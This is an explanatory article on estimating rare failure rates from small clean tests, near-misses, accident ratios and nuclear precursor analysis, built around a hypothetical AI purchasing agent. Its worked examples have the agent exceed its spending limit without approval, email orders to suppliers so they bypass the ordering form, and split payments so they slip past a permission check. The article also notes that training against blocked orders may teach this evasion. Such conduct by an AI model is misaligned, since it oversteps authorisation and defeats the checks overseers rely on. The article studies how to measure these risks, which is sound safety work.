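# Extrapolating rare AI failure rates from near-misses and tail models

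## Why can a clean test not show that failures are rare enough?

Rare-failure estimation means working out how often a system will fail when its failures are too rare to turn up in testing. Engineers have needed it for aircraft software, nuclear reactors and self-driving cars. AI developers need it because they test a model on thousands of examples and then release it to handle millions or billions. A system's deployment scale is the number of requests or tasks it handles in real use. A failure here is an output or action of the kind the developer wants to prevent, judged yes or no. A failure that breaks a rule or a law is called a violation.

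Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a language model that can act through other software, for its routine buying. The agent reads requests from staff, compares suppliers and places orders. Any order above a set spending limit without a manager's approval is a violation. Before launch, auditors run the agent on 10,000 test tasks and find no violations. The company plans to run 10 million tasks a year. The audit gives its managers much less reason than it seems to conclude that violations will be rare.

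### What 10,000 clean tasks rule out

Suppose that every task carries the same small chance p of a violation, and that the outcome of one task has no bearing on the next. All n tasks in a test then come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The useful thing to know is how large p could be before a clean result would count as a surprise, and by convention a surprise is something with a chance below 5%. So set

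(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and what remains is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, put it in front of surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths and sometimes no complications at all. They credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it for n above 30.

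The upper limit on the purchasing agent's failure rate is 3 in 10,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates a language model's expected failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability. At ten million tasks a year, the upper limit comes to 3,000 violations a year. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to 3,000, and the audit does little to narrow that range.

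| True violation rate | Chance that 10,000 tasks show no violation | Expected violations in 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 10,000 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 1 |

An agent from either of the last two rows would almost certainly pass, though one would break the rules a hundred times as often as the other. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues, also reports that language models with indistinguishable accuracy on standard benchmarks of school mathematics problems can differ substantially in estimated failure rates.

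The auditors would need about 30 million clean tasks, three years of the agent's entire workload, to show with the same 95% confidence that it averages no more than one violation a year. If they found a single violation, they would need about 47 million tasks. An agent with a true rate of exactly one in 10 million would still have a 63% chance of at least one violation in any given year.

Even these figures make the audit look more conclusive than it is. If the auditors generated their 10,000 tasks from 200 templates, a violation that depends on the template had only 200 chances to appear. If the person or program judging the runs catches only half of the violations, the upper bound on the violation rate doubles to 6 in 10,000.

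### An old limit in engineering

The same problem arises with ordinary software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a computer that is allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer fails on average once in about 10 billion hours, so waiting for one failure in one copy would take about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running side by side, it would still take 114 years. The paper also considers a more efficient method, which is to fix each bug as it appears and project the improvement forward. For six real programs, finding the last bug that had to be fixed before the projection met the target would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

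Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* with a Bayesian argument, which starts from an observer's beliefs and updates them on the evidence. If the observer has no prior belief about a program, and it has run without failure for a time t₀, the chance that it survives a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and an even chance of lasting a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free running first. By the same formula, after 10,000 clean tasks the purchasing agent has an even chance of completing the next 10,000 without failure, and about a one in a thousand chance of a clean year.

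Systems deployed at large scale can need extremely low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini note that the limit for civil aircraft, one catastrophic failure per billion hours, still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They attribute the difficulty of demonstrating such low rates to "the paucity of evidence" and do not expect better statistics to reduce it.

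In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who at the time caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate has to rest on about 96 deaths. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. By 2016, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

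In the same report, crashes of any severity are far more common than deaths, at 190 reported per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that the cars crash no more often than that. Test driving can measure common events like these, but they are not the ones people most want to prevent.

A reasonable objection to this argument is that nobody puts a car on the road knowing only its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to an engineers' mailing list, raises this objection and describes a better calculation for the RAND problem, which starts from the confidence that design and earlier checks already justify, then works out how much the safe miles add. But according to the post, strong claims are still hard to prove, and the answer depends heavily on the initial confidence. Littlewood and Strigini had also found that an observer who wants to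 believe in a median of a million hours to failure, but can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe it beforehand.

Cheap computing has extended what testing can show, but there is still a limit. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that engineers can now simulate very long tests, but that the doubt then shifts to whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted. They also deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit, and say that what can be shown depends on the system and the budget. AI developers are in some ways better placed than aircraft makers, since a purchasing agent can work through millions of simulated orders. They are worse placed in that evidence about one model does not simply carry over to its successor, and OpenAI put four models of its GPT-5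 series into use between August 2025 and March 2026.

### Too few tests, or the wrong ones

A test can fall short of real use because it is too small or because it is different in kind, and the two problems need largely different remedies. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) formally separates them. Test and real queries may come from different distributions. Even when the distributions are identical, there can be many orders of magnitude more real queries than test queries. According to the paper, safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The purchasing agent's year of use is about a thousand times larger than its audit.

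The rule of three accounts only for the number of test tasks, and it assumes that the 10,000 tasks are a random draw from those the agent will really receive. Suppose that one real request in 1,000 comes with an invoice in a foreign currency, that the agent misreads the amount and overspends on one in ten of these, and that the audit includes no such invoices. The company would see 1,000 violations a year, but even an audit of 30 million tasks would find none if it also left out foreign-currency invoices.

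Developers can address the difference in kind by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an earlier OpenAI model, delete the last reply and have the new model write it instead. They argue that because these conversations are a representative sample, coverage depends largely on how many are simulated and how well the auditors spot misbehaviour in the results. Accuracy is a separate matter, and the estimated rates match those in real use unevenly.

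A test can be too small to catch failures that will occur in deployment. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that its method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a rate just below that limit, the purchasing agent would commit up to 50 violations a year. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of a million. Schwarzer and Niekum give a more extreme example in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). If one prompt in 100 million makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a million test prompts will probably include no such prompts, while a deployment of 10 billion will include about a hundred.

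### What extrapolation adds

If an audit scores 10,000 runs only as pass or fail and finds no failures, the result supports no tighter upper limit on the failure rate than 3/n. Extrapolation also requires a more detailed record of each run and an assumption that links that record to failures nobody has seen. Researchers have used three kinds of record.

A near-miss is an event that could have become a failure or accident but did not. A precursor is a near-miss that completes some of the steps on a known path to an accident, so analysts can estimate the chance of the remaining steps. Suppose a purchasing agent fills in an order above its limit, and only a final check of the form sends it back to ask the manager. No violation has occurred, but one would have if the check had failed, and auditors can measure separately how often it fails. Developers of self-driving cars do something similar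 when they work out whether a car would have crashed if the test driver had not taken the wheel. The estimate depends on analysts knowing the path and having the right odds for the steps that did not happen.

A closeness score measures how near a run came to a violation, which occurs when the score crosses a threshold. It can be used without knowing the steps that lead to a violation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies models that run on far too long, and scores each response by its length. For the purchasing agent, the score might be the size of an unapproved order as a share of the spending limit. This method assumes that the pattern among the highest scores continues up to the threshold and past it, which can easily be false. An agent that reliably stops at its limit may place many orders at 98% of the limit and none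 at 101%.

The third record, the elicitation probability, is the chance that a fixed prompt produces the failure when sampled once. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce the failure on one run and not on another. An awkward request that caused no violation in the audit might cause 20 if the auditors ran it 10,000 times, an elicitation probability of 0.2%. Jones and colleagues found small but non-zero elicitation probabilities for many queries, including some that the model refuses nearly every time.

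Scores and elicitation probabilities both have a tail, the end of the distribution where the highest values lie. The riskiest of 10 million requests in a year will probably be further out in the tail than any of 10,000 test requests, and the forecaster must estimate how much further. Jones and colleagues do this by plotting the ten highest values on a suitable scale and extending a straight line through them, which they call the Gumbel-tail method. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the work by Anthropic, where most of the team is based, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature at depths that are hard to reach.

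An estimate extrapolated from observable failures can be wrong because of something those observations don't reveal. Butler and Finelli described such a case in 1993. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote, so that the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, the system should fail about three times in 10 billion hours. But suppose the versions share a weakness and fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, so the engineers would conclude that the failures were independent, and their estimate would be too low by a factor of about 300. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they saw far more joint failures than independence predicts, but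 only because their programs failed often, about seven times in 10,000 inputs. An experiment can expose a false assumption like independence where failures are common enough to observe, but it cannot confirm a true one at the much lower rates for which engineers need it.

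## Do counts of minor accidents predict serious ones?

The oldest way to estimate serious accidents from lesser ones is to count the lesser ones and divide by a fixed number. Suppose the purchasing agent's auditors knew that the ordering form blocks 300 over-limit orders for every one that goes through. If they saw 30 blocked orders in their 10,000 tasks, they could estimate a violation rate of about one in 100,000, or 100 violations a year, without having seen one. Safety managers in factories and mines have reasoned like this since the 1930s.

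### Where the ratios came from

Herbert Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at an insurance company, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers later drew these figures as a triangle or pyramid, with the major injury at the top. In the late 1960s Frank Bird produced another version that included property damage. For each serious injury, it had 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 incidents that caused neither injury nor damage.

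Heinrich's "major injuries" included milder cases than the term suggests. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, points out that they covered any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, while minor injuries needed only first aid. Manuele, a safety consultant, describes a safety director who thought his company had confirmed Heinrich's ratio because it had one death and 30 injuries that kept people off work, although all 31 cases were major by Heinrich's definitions.

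Nobody can check how Heinrich arrived at his figures, because nobody has found his files. In the first edition of his book he mentioned only an "absorbing study". In the fourth, 28 years later, he said it covered more than 5,000 cases. Later accounts give larger numbers, about 50,000 incidents in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) and more than 75,000 in *Heinrich's Pyramid*, a blog post by the insurer MEMIC. The 75,000 figure probably comes from a different study, in which Heinrich used 12,000 insurance claims and 63,000 factory records to work out what causes accidents. According to *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), it is also unclear whether his data came from one site or a whole industry.

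Heinrich's account of what the 330 accidents had in common changed too. In the first edition they all had the same cause, in the second they were "of the same kind", and from the third onwards they also involved the same person. He never explained the changes. Manuele doubts that the data existed at all, since a sample of 5,000 would have needed more than 4,500 files on accidents that hurt nobody, and companies rarely keep such files. He also points out that Heinrich's ratio would give a builder who steps backwards through an unguarded opening on the tenth floor ten chances in eleven of escaping unhurt.

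Bird had far more data, over 1.7 million accidents according to MEMIC. But incidents without injury or damage, the 600 in his ratio, seldom leave a record.

The triangle still has a sensible idea behind it. *Evaluación de la Incidencia de accidentes e incidentes en accidentes graves* (Marshall, 2015), a project report, illustrates it with falls on building sites. Most are from a low height and do little harm, some are from higher up and cause serious injuries, and eventually one is fatal. If a firm's carelessness determines how often its workers fall, and the height determines how badly they are hurt, then the many minor falls do carry information about the rare fatal one.

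### Do sites with more minor accidents have more deaths?

People who cite the accident triangle may be making any of three claims. The first is that sites with many minor accidents also tend to have more serious ones. The second is that the ratio between them is constant, so a manager can calculate the number of serious accidents from the number of minor ones. The third and boldest is that a company that cuts its minor accidents will cut its serious ones in proportion. These claims need different evidence, and the first has the most support.

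Yorio and Moore used the records that American mines must file with their safety regulator. They followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 and counted 668 cases of a mine having at least one death in a year. They tested whether the number of lesser events at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. The results are odds ratios, the factor by which the odds of a fatal year rise with each additional event the year before.

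| Each additional event in the previous year | Odds ratio, event type alone | Odds ratio, allowing for hours worked and the other event types |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury needing only medical treatment | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

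Each type of event predicts deaths when considered alone. Much of this is because mines where workers put in more hours have more accidents of every kind. Once the model adjusts for hours and the other types of event, the two middle categories, which include most of the injuries, add almost nothing to the prediction.

Events with no injury still predict deaths, if weakly. They are the bottom layer of the triangle, but the ones in these data were serious. Mines have to report a specific list of events even when nobody is hurt, including fires, explosions, roof falls and failures of hoisting equipment. About three quarters of the 22,140 reports concerned falls of rock from the roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone. Yorio and Moore speculate that such events may share more causes with fatal accidents than ordinary injuries do.

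The study does not establish a stable number of minor events that equals one serious injury. Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 events without injury have the same effect as one disabling injury, but they add up increases that the model multiplies. Since 1.08 to the power of 25 is about 6.6, the right number is nearer 25, or about 16 in the version that allows for hours worked. The triangle also depends on how the analyst sorts injuries. With the regulator's categories, the middle layers are in the wrong order, but when they grouped mines by total days lost, the risk rose steadily. After allowing for hours worked, mines with more than 100 lost days had 2.69 times the odds of a death the next year as mines with none, while mines with 16 or fewer were no different from mines with none.

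### Is the ratio constant?

The largest test of a constant ratio comes from Chile. Marshall, Hirmas and Singer (2018), in *Heinrich's pyramid and occupational safety*, analysed more than 50,000 companies over 28 months. They modelled the number of accidents at each company separately from the split between minor, serious and fatal ones, then checked whether the split changed with the accident rate. They concluded that the ratio varies, but so little that managers can treat it as constant.

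The share of accidents that are serious varies between industries. The tables in Marshall show that about 35 in every 1,000 accidents in mining and quarrying were serious, compared with five in manufacturing and one in health and social services. A hospital that applied the mining ratio to its own accident count would overestimate its serious accidents by a factor of about 35.

Within an industry the differences look much smaller. The measure is an elasticity, the percentage change in the odds that an accident is fatal when the accident rate rises by 1%. An elasticity of zero means deaths fall in proportion to all other accidents, so the triangle holds exactly, while one of about −1 means deaths stay the same however far the total falls. The estimate for manufacturing was −0.072, and no industry's estimate was further from zero than −0.1. At the manufacturing estimate, a company with half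 the accident rate of another would have about 47% fewer deaths per worker, compared with 50% if the ratio were constant.

That is very close, but the method favours such a result. Most of the sites had no deaths in 28 months, so the model cannot estimate a site's share of fatal accidents from that site's records alone. It combines those records with the average for all sites, which carries as much weight as 60 accidents, whereas sites with any accidents had about eight each. The estimated shares would therefore look similar across sites even if the true ones differed a good deal. Marshall also acknowledges that the study compares companies with one another rather than following each one as its accident rate changes, which would take decades of data.

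### Does cutting minor accidents cut serious ones?

Even if every site had the same ratio of minor to serious accidents, that would not show that reducing minor accidents reduces serious ones. Suppose a factory's accidents have two causes. Each year, cluttered floors produce 10,000 minor accidents and one serious one, and a badly guarded press produces 100 minor accidents and 10 serious ones. Together they produce 10,100 minor accidents and 11 serious ones, a ratio of about 918 to 1.

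| | Minor events | Serious events | Serious events predicted by the 918 to 1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 10,100 | 11 | 11 |
| Cause A cut by 90% | 1,100 | 10.1 | 1.2 |
| Cause B cut by 90% | 10,010 | 2 | 10.9 |

If the managers clear the floors, minor events fall by 89%, but serious ones fall only to 10.1 a year, not to the 1.2 that the ratio predicts. If they guard the press instead, serious events fall by 82% while the minor count hardly changes, so a manager who judges the work by that count will think it failed. A second factory of the same type and twice the size would have 20,200 minor events and 22 serious ones. A researcher comparing such factories would find a perfect correlation and a constant ratio, but neither would help predict the effect of clearing the floors.

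Managers have a reason to start with cause A. As Marshall notes, the usual indicators weight trivial and dangerous accidents equally, and most accidents are trivial, so a company trying to improve its figures will mostly work on trivial risks.

Some national figures also show serious accidents falling less than minor ones. Manuele cites American data on workers' compensation claims from 1999 to 2003. Claims of $10,000 to $50,000 fell only about a third as much as claims under $2,000, and claims above $50,000 only about a fifth as much. Marshall reports that non-fatal accidents in the United States fell by 51% over 15 years and fatal ones by 25.5%. Deaths did fall, so the two are related, but a manager who relied on a fixed ratio would have expected deaths to fall twice as much. Part of the gap may come from firms reporting fewer small injuries.

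Yorio and Moore expect a mine that reduces its less serious incidents to have fewer deaths too, by "an unknown proportion". Even this goes slightly beyond their evidence, because they observed mines and did not test the effect of deliberately reducing such incidents.

Bellamy (2015) offers a more useful rule, arguing that lesser accidents can help prevent major ones as long as the comparison stays within one type of hazard. Falls from ladders are some evidence about falls from roofs, but not about gas explosions. In the factory example, the 100 minor events at the press are a good guide to the 10 serious ones, but pooling them with the 10,000 from cluttered floors hides that relationship.

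### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. It escaped through a stack that was open to the air, and the explosions and fires that followed killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that the refinery's rate of recordable injuries had been a third of the industry average, although three workers had died there in 2004.

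The injury rate was low because it mostly reflected a different kind of accident. The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) says companies at the time typically relied on figures for injuries such as those from slips, trips and falls. Keeping flammable liquid inside a tower depends on working gauges, maintenance and staffing. One of the root causes the CSB listed was that BP's senior executives measured and rewarded personal safety without giving process safety the same emphasis.

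The unit that exploded had a long history of releases, fires and other incidents. These were the right type of near-miss to serve as warnings, but a manager who counted only injuries would have missed any that hurt nobody. After the disaster, BP began to track fires, explosions, leaks and overdue inspections, and in 2010 the industry adopted a standard set of indicators for process safety.

The weakness of injury rates was already known. After an explosion killed 23 people at a Phillips 66 plant in 1989, the federal workplace safety regulator noted that the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing by the usual measures, and promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when choosing which plants to inspect. Yet from 1995 until the Texas City explosion, it carried out no planned comprehensive process safety inspections of refineries. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion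 may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) reported that Carolyn Merritt, who had just stepped down as the CSB's chair, feared that BP's mistake might be widespread in the American process industry.

One disaster shows that a plant can have a low injury rate and a high risk of catastrophe at the same time, which could not happen if a single fixed ratio linked minor accidents to serious ones. It cannot show that a low injury rate is a bad sign, because inquiries do not cover refineries that have few injuries and do not explode.

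### What gets reported

Every ratio also depends on people reporting minor events. A death is hard to hide, but a worker who trips and gets up may tell nobody. Suppose 600 near-misses happen at a site each year and workers report half of them. If a new manager persuades them to report 90%, the count rises from 300 to 540, and a fixed ratio predicts 80% more serious accidents although the site is as dangerous as before. If a manager punishes people who report bad news, the count and the forecast will both fall, even if the site is no safer. The CSB found that managers at Texas City did not encourage people to report bad news.

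Yorio and Moore list under-reporting as a limitation of their study, even though American mines are legally required to report. Voluntary reports are even harder to interpret. Haas, Demich and McGuire (2020) studied a company that produces aggregates, such as gravel, where workers recorded 249 near-misses in a single quarter of 2018. They note that most companies require near-miss reports, but that it is unclear how useful the reports are or how they affect what companies do about risk.

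### What a ratio for an AI system would need

For counts of minor events to predict serious ones in an AI system, the two would have to share a cause. Suppose a company runs its purchasing agent on a million real tasks. The ordering form blocks 3,000 orders above the spending limit, and 10 others go through without approval, a ratio of 300 to 1. An engineer then finds in the logs that the agent emailed eight of the 10 straight to the supplier, bypassing the form. Only two went through the form, so the ratio for that route is 1,500 to 1. Because the form can't block emailed orders, the company could halve the number of blocked orders without preventing any emailed ones.

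Even the 1,500 is a rough estimate because it rests on only two violations. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 400 to about 12,000 to 1. Measuring a ratio requires some serious events, so a developer who has seen none must borrow one from another system or an earlier model. The developer can then only assume that failures in that system had the same causes, in the same proportions, as failures in the new one.

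Reporting would also have to stay steady. Software can log every blocked order without relying on anyone's honesty, but the count still depends on the rules for blocking, and on the program that reads the logs if the company uses one to look for subtler near-misses. If an update makes that program flag half as many events, the forecast of violations also halves, though the agent has not changed. Training can also change the ratio of blocked orders to violations. If developers penalise the agent whenever the form blocks an order, it may learn to ask a manager first or to order by email instead. Both reduce blocked orders, but only asking a manager reduces violations.

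Engineers who know the path to a failure can work from precursors instead of borrowing a ratio.

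## How is a near-miss given a probability of having become an accident?

Precursor analysis estimates, for each near-miss, the probability that all the remaining safeguards would also have failed, whereas a fixed accident ratio gives every near-miss the same weight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this analysis for American reactors since 1979, in its Accident Sequence Precursor program. The program estimates the probability of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and may melt.

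A review committee had recommended such work in 1978. The following March, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the NRC set up the program that summer. Sattison (2004) writes in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that after the accident, people asked how close other events had come to the same result.

### Scoring one event

Analysts place the event on an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and splits at each safeguard into two branches, one where it works and one where it fails. Some paths end safely and others end in core damage.

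Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, analyze a real case in which a plant lost its outside power supply. The plant still had to cool its reactor fuel, which keeps producing heat after a shutdown. For anything that failed, the analysts replace the usual failure probability with the chance that the crew could not have restored it in time. They use four values, from 0.04 for a fault that operators could routinely correct from the control room to 0.58 for one that looked beyond repair in the time available. They gave the lost power supply 0.34. A safeguard that worked, or that the plant never needed, keeps its ordinary failure probability because it could have failed.

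The analysts then multiply the probabilities along each path to core damage and add up the paths.

| Path to core damage | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power stays off and the auxiliary feedwater system, which removes heat from the reactor, fails | 0.34 × 0.00027 | 9.2 in 100,000 |
| Outside power stays off, emergency power fails, and auxiliary feedwater then fails too | 0.34 × 0.00036 × 0.12 | 1.5 in 100,000 |
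| Remaining paths, in which a relief valve sticks open | | 0.01 in 100,000 |

The total, about one in 9,400, is the event's conditional core damage probability. On the first path, another set of pumps might have saved the core, but Cottrell and colleagues left them out of the calculation because crews had no procedure for using them that way before Three Mile Island.

The ordinary failure probabilities come from operating records. Auxiliary feedwater had failed eight times in 288 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Allowing for the chance of repair, the analysts counted these as 2.14 failures. To get a probability, they also needed the number of times plants had called on the system, which they estimated at 7,862, including routine tests. Dividing 2.14 by 7,862 gives a failure probability of 0.00027.

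In some precursors, no emergency occurs, but equipment is found to have been broken. The analysts then estimate how likely the plant was to need that equipment while it was broken. In one case, a faulty circuit disabled emergency power for 7.5 hours. Plants lost outside power for a dangerous length of time about 0.0275 times per reactor-year, which gives a chance of 2.4 in 100,000 over those hours. Accounting for the rest of the tree lowers the probability of core damage to about 7 in 10 million. The analysts also subtract the risk the plant would have faced with everything working, so that the score measures only the risk the fault added.

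### Thresholds, counts and rates

An event qualifies as a precursor if its probability of core damage, or the increase in that probability, is at least one in a million. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an "important" precursor reaches one in 10,000 and a "significant" one reaches one in 1,000. For some events that shut a reactor down, the qualifying threshold is higher and depends on the plant. In the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana scored 6 in a million but did not qualify because the plant's threshold was 18 in a million.

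Plants sent the NRC 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts screened out 141 and examined the other 24, nine of which were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period of the program. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the decade's total risk from precursors.

To turn the scores into a rate, analysts add the probabilities of the k precursors and divide by the reactor-years of operation, T:

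core damage rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k) / T

The program's first study reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors, and estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981, Cottrell and colleagues found 58 precursors, nearly twice as many per year, but the estimated rate fell to 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years. A count of near-misses alone would have suggested that the industry was becoming more dangerous. Sattison attributes the drop in the estimated rate partly to more reliable systems and added protection. He also warns against reading a long-run trend into the program's reports, because the NRC has often changed its selection rules and models.

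### Davis-Besse

The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list dates from 27 February 2002. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel. The acid had eaten a cavity through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to contain the high-pressure water.

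The lining had not burst, so the analysts estimated the chance that it would, and then the chance that the plant's emergency cooling would fail. They included two other faults that engineers found at the plant. Debris might have clogged the sump that the pumps would have drawn on to recirculate spilled water, and the high-pressure pumps might have degraded while recirculating it. The combined score was 6 in 1,000.

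That is about 60 times the score of the power loss in the worked example, and it combines three problems that might have looked minor if reported separately. It is also less certain, because plants lose outside power often enough for analysts to estimate the frequency, but no such record exists for a corroded vessel lid resting on its lining.

### Adding up the scores counts some risks twice

Critics objected early on to how the program calculated its rate. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a safety body the industry set up after Three Mile Island, questioned adding real failures to the estimated failure probabilities of safeguards that had worked.

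As a simplified example, suppose an agent attempts a million forbidden payments, each of which must pass two checks. The first check misses 1% of attempts, and the second misses 1% of those that reach it, so about 100 payments should get through. An analyst who scores each attempt as described above gets a different total.

| Where the attempt ended | Attempts | Score for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
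| Stopped by the first check | 990,000 | 0.0001 | 99 |
| Stopped by the second check | 9,900 | 0.01 | 99 |
| Went through | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All attempts | 1,000,000 | | 298 |

The total is three times too high because it counts the first check's misses twice, once by raising the score of every attempt that check stopped and again as near-misses. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares the NRC's sum with three alternative estimators on data from 1990 to 1993. The true rate is unknown, so the comparison can only show how far the estimators differ.

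Three Mile Island caused a similar dispute. The first study gave the accident a probability of one. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, point out that this alone guaranteed an estimate of at least one accident in 432 reactor-years (2.3 per 1,000), before the study added any near-misses. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, also consider this over-counting, since the relief valve that stuck open might have closed.

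### How far does the answer depend on the tree?

INPO also rescored the 52 most serious events in the first study. All but one of its new figures were lower, some by a factor of 100. The best-known case is the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which destroyed cables that controlled safety systems. The first study put the chance of core damage at 0.39, and INPO put it below 0.004. The two groups used similar trees but assigned different probabilities to the branches. For example, the study assumed that high-pressure cooling had failed, while INPO gave that failure a probability of 5%.

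Basin and colleagues had a reason to defend the original study, because their employer, Science Applications, had done much of it. They nevertheless concluded that the scores were reasonable for ranking events and comparing periods, but that nobody should treat the resulting rate as a prediction. The early trees were generic, although the reliability of auxiliary feedwater varied between plants by as much as a factor of 100. The NRC has since built models of individual plants, and it gives each operator 30 days to comment on a precursor analysis before publishing it.

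A more detailed tree still covers only the accidents that somebody thought to include. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models missed 30% of the accident precursors of any real significance in the United States between 2000 and 2010. The model for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has more than 200 ways for an accident to begin and millions of sequences, but nobody can prove that the list is complete. Most of the NRC's models leave out fires inside the plant, like the one that nearly destroyed the core at Browns Ferry, so analysts have to judge that risk separately.

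The program's defenders can reply that precursors are a good way to find gaps in the model. Sattison argues that when an event fits nowhere on the tree, the model may be inadequate and the analysts should extend it. That works for paths that produce near-misses before an accident.

Wheatley and colleagues also compared the estimates with the accident record. Commercial reactors had suffered five core damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, three of them at Fukushima in 2011, or 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years. Their precursor-based estimate for American plants fell by about a factor of 100 after Three Mile Island and supports a recent rate below one per 10,000. They caution that this estimate may not fully capture rare events more severe than the plants were designed to withstand, like the one that caused the Fukushima accident.

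### The purchasing agent's permission check

Suppose that during the purchasing agent's audit of 10,000 tasks, the agent tried 40 times to make an unapproved payment above its limit, and each time a permission check in the payment system refused it. The tree has two steps, an attempt and a miss by the check, so

violation rate = attempt rate × miss rate

Multilevel splitting, a way of simulating rare failures, multiplies steps in the same manner.

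The attempt rate is 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. The check stopped all 40 attempts, but 40 successes are too few to pin down how often it misses. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the miss rate could be as high as about 7%. Multiplying 0.4% by 7% gives about 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 violations a year, the same limit the auditors had before they knew about the 40 attempts. The number of attempts cancels out, since (40/n) × (3/40) is 3/n, so with no other information, the near-misses have not improved the estimate.

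The auditors can improve the estimate by testing the check alone. They send it many forbidden payments, without waiting for the agent to attempt them, and find that it misses 0.1%. The estimated violation rate falls to 0.4% × 0.1%, or 4 in a million, which is 40 violations a year. If the check stopped 3,000 test payments in a row, the auditors could be 95% confident that it misses no more than 0.1%. To support the same estimate by running the agent from start to finish, they would need 750,000 tasks without a violation.

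This gain depends entirely on the test payments being as easy to catch as the real ones. Suppose that 5% of the agent's real attempts split an order into several smaller payments, that the check misses half of those, and that the auditors' test payments included none. In a year of 40,000 attempts, 2,000 would be split orders, and 1,000 of those would go through. With 38 misses among the other attempts, the total would be 1,038 violations, about 26 times the estimate. The audit might have given no warning, because the check would still have had about a one in three chance of stopping all 40 real attempts. The auditors could reduce this risk by replaying those 40 attempts in many variations instead of inventing test payments.

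The estimate also leaves out violations that never reach the check, such as orders emailed straight to a supplier.

### Safeguards that fail together

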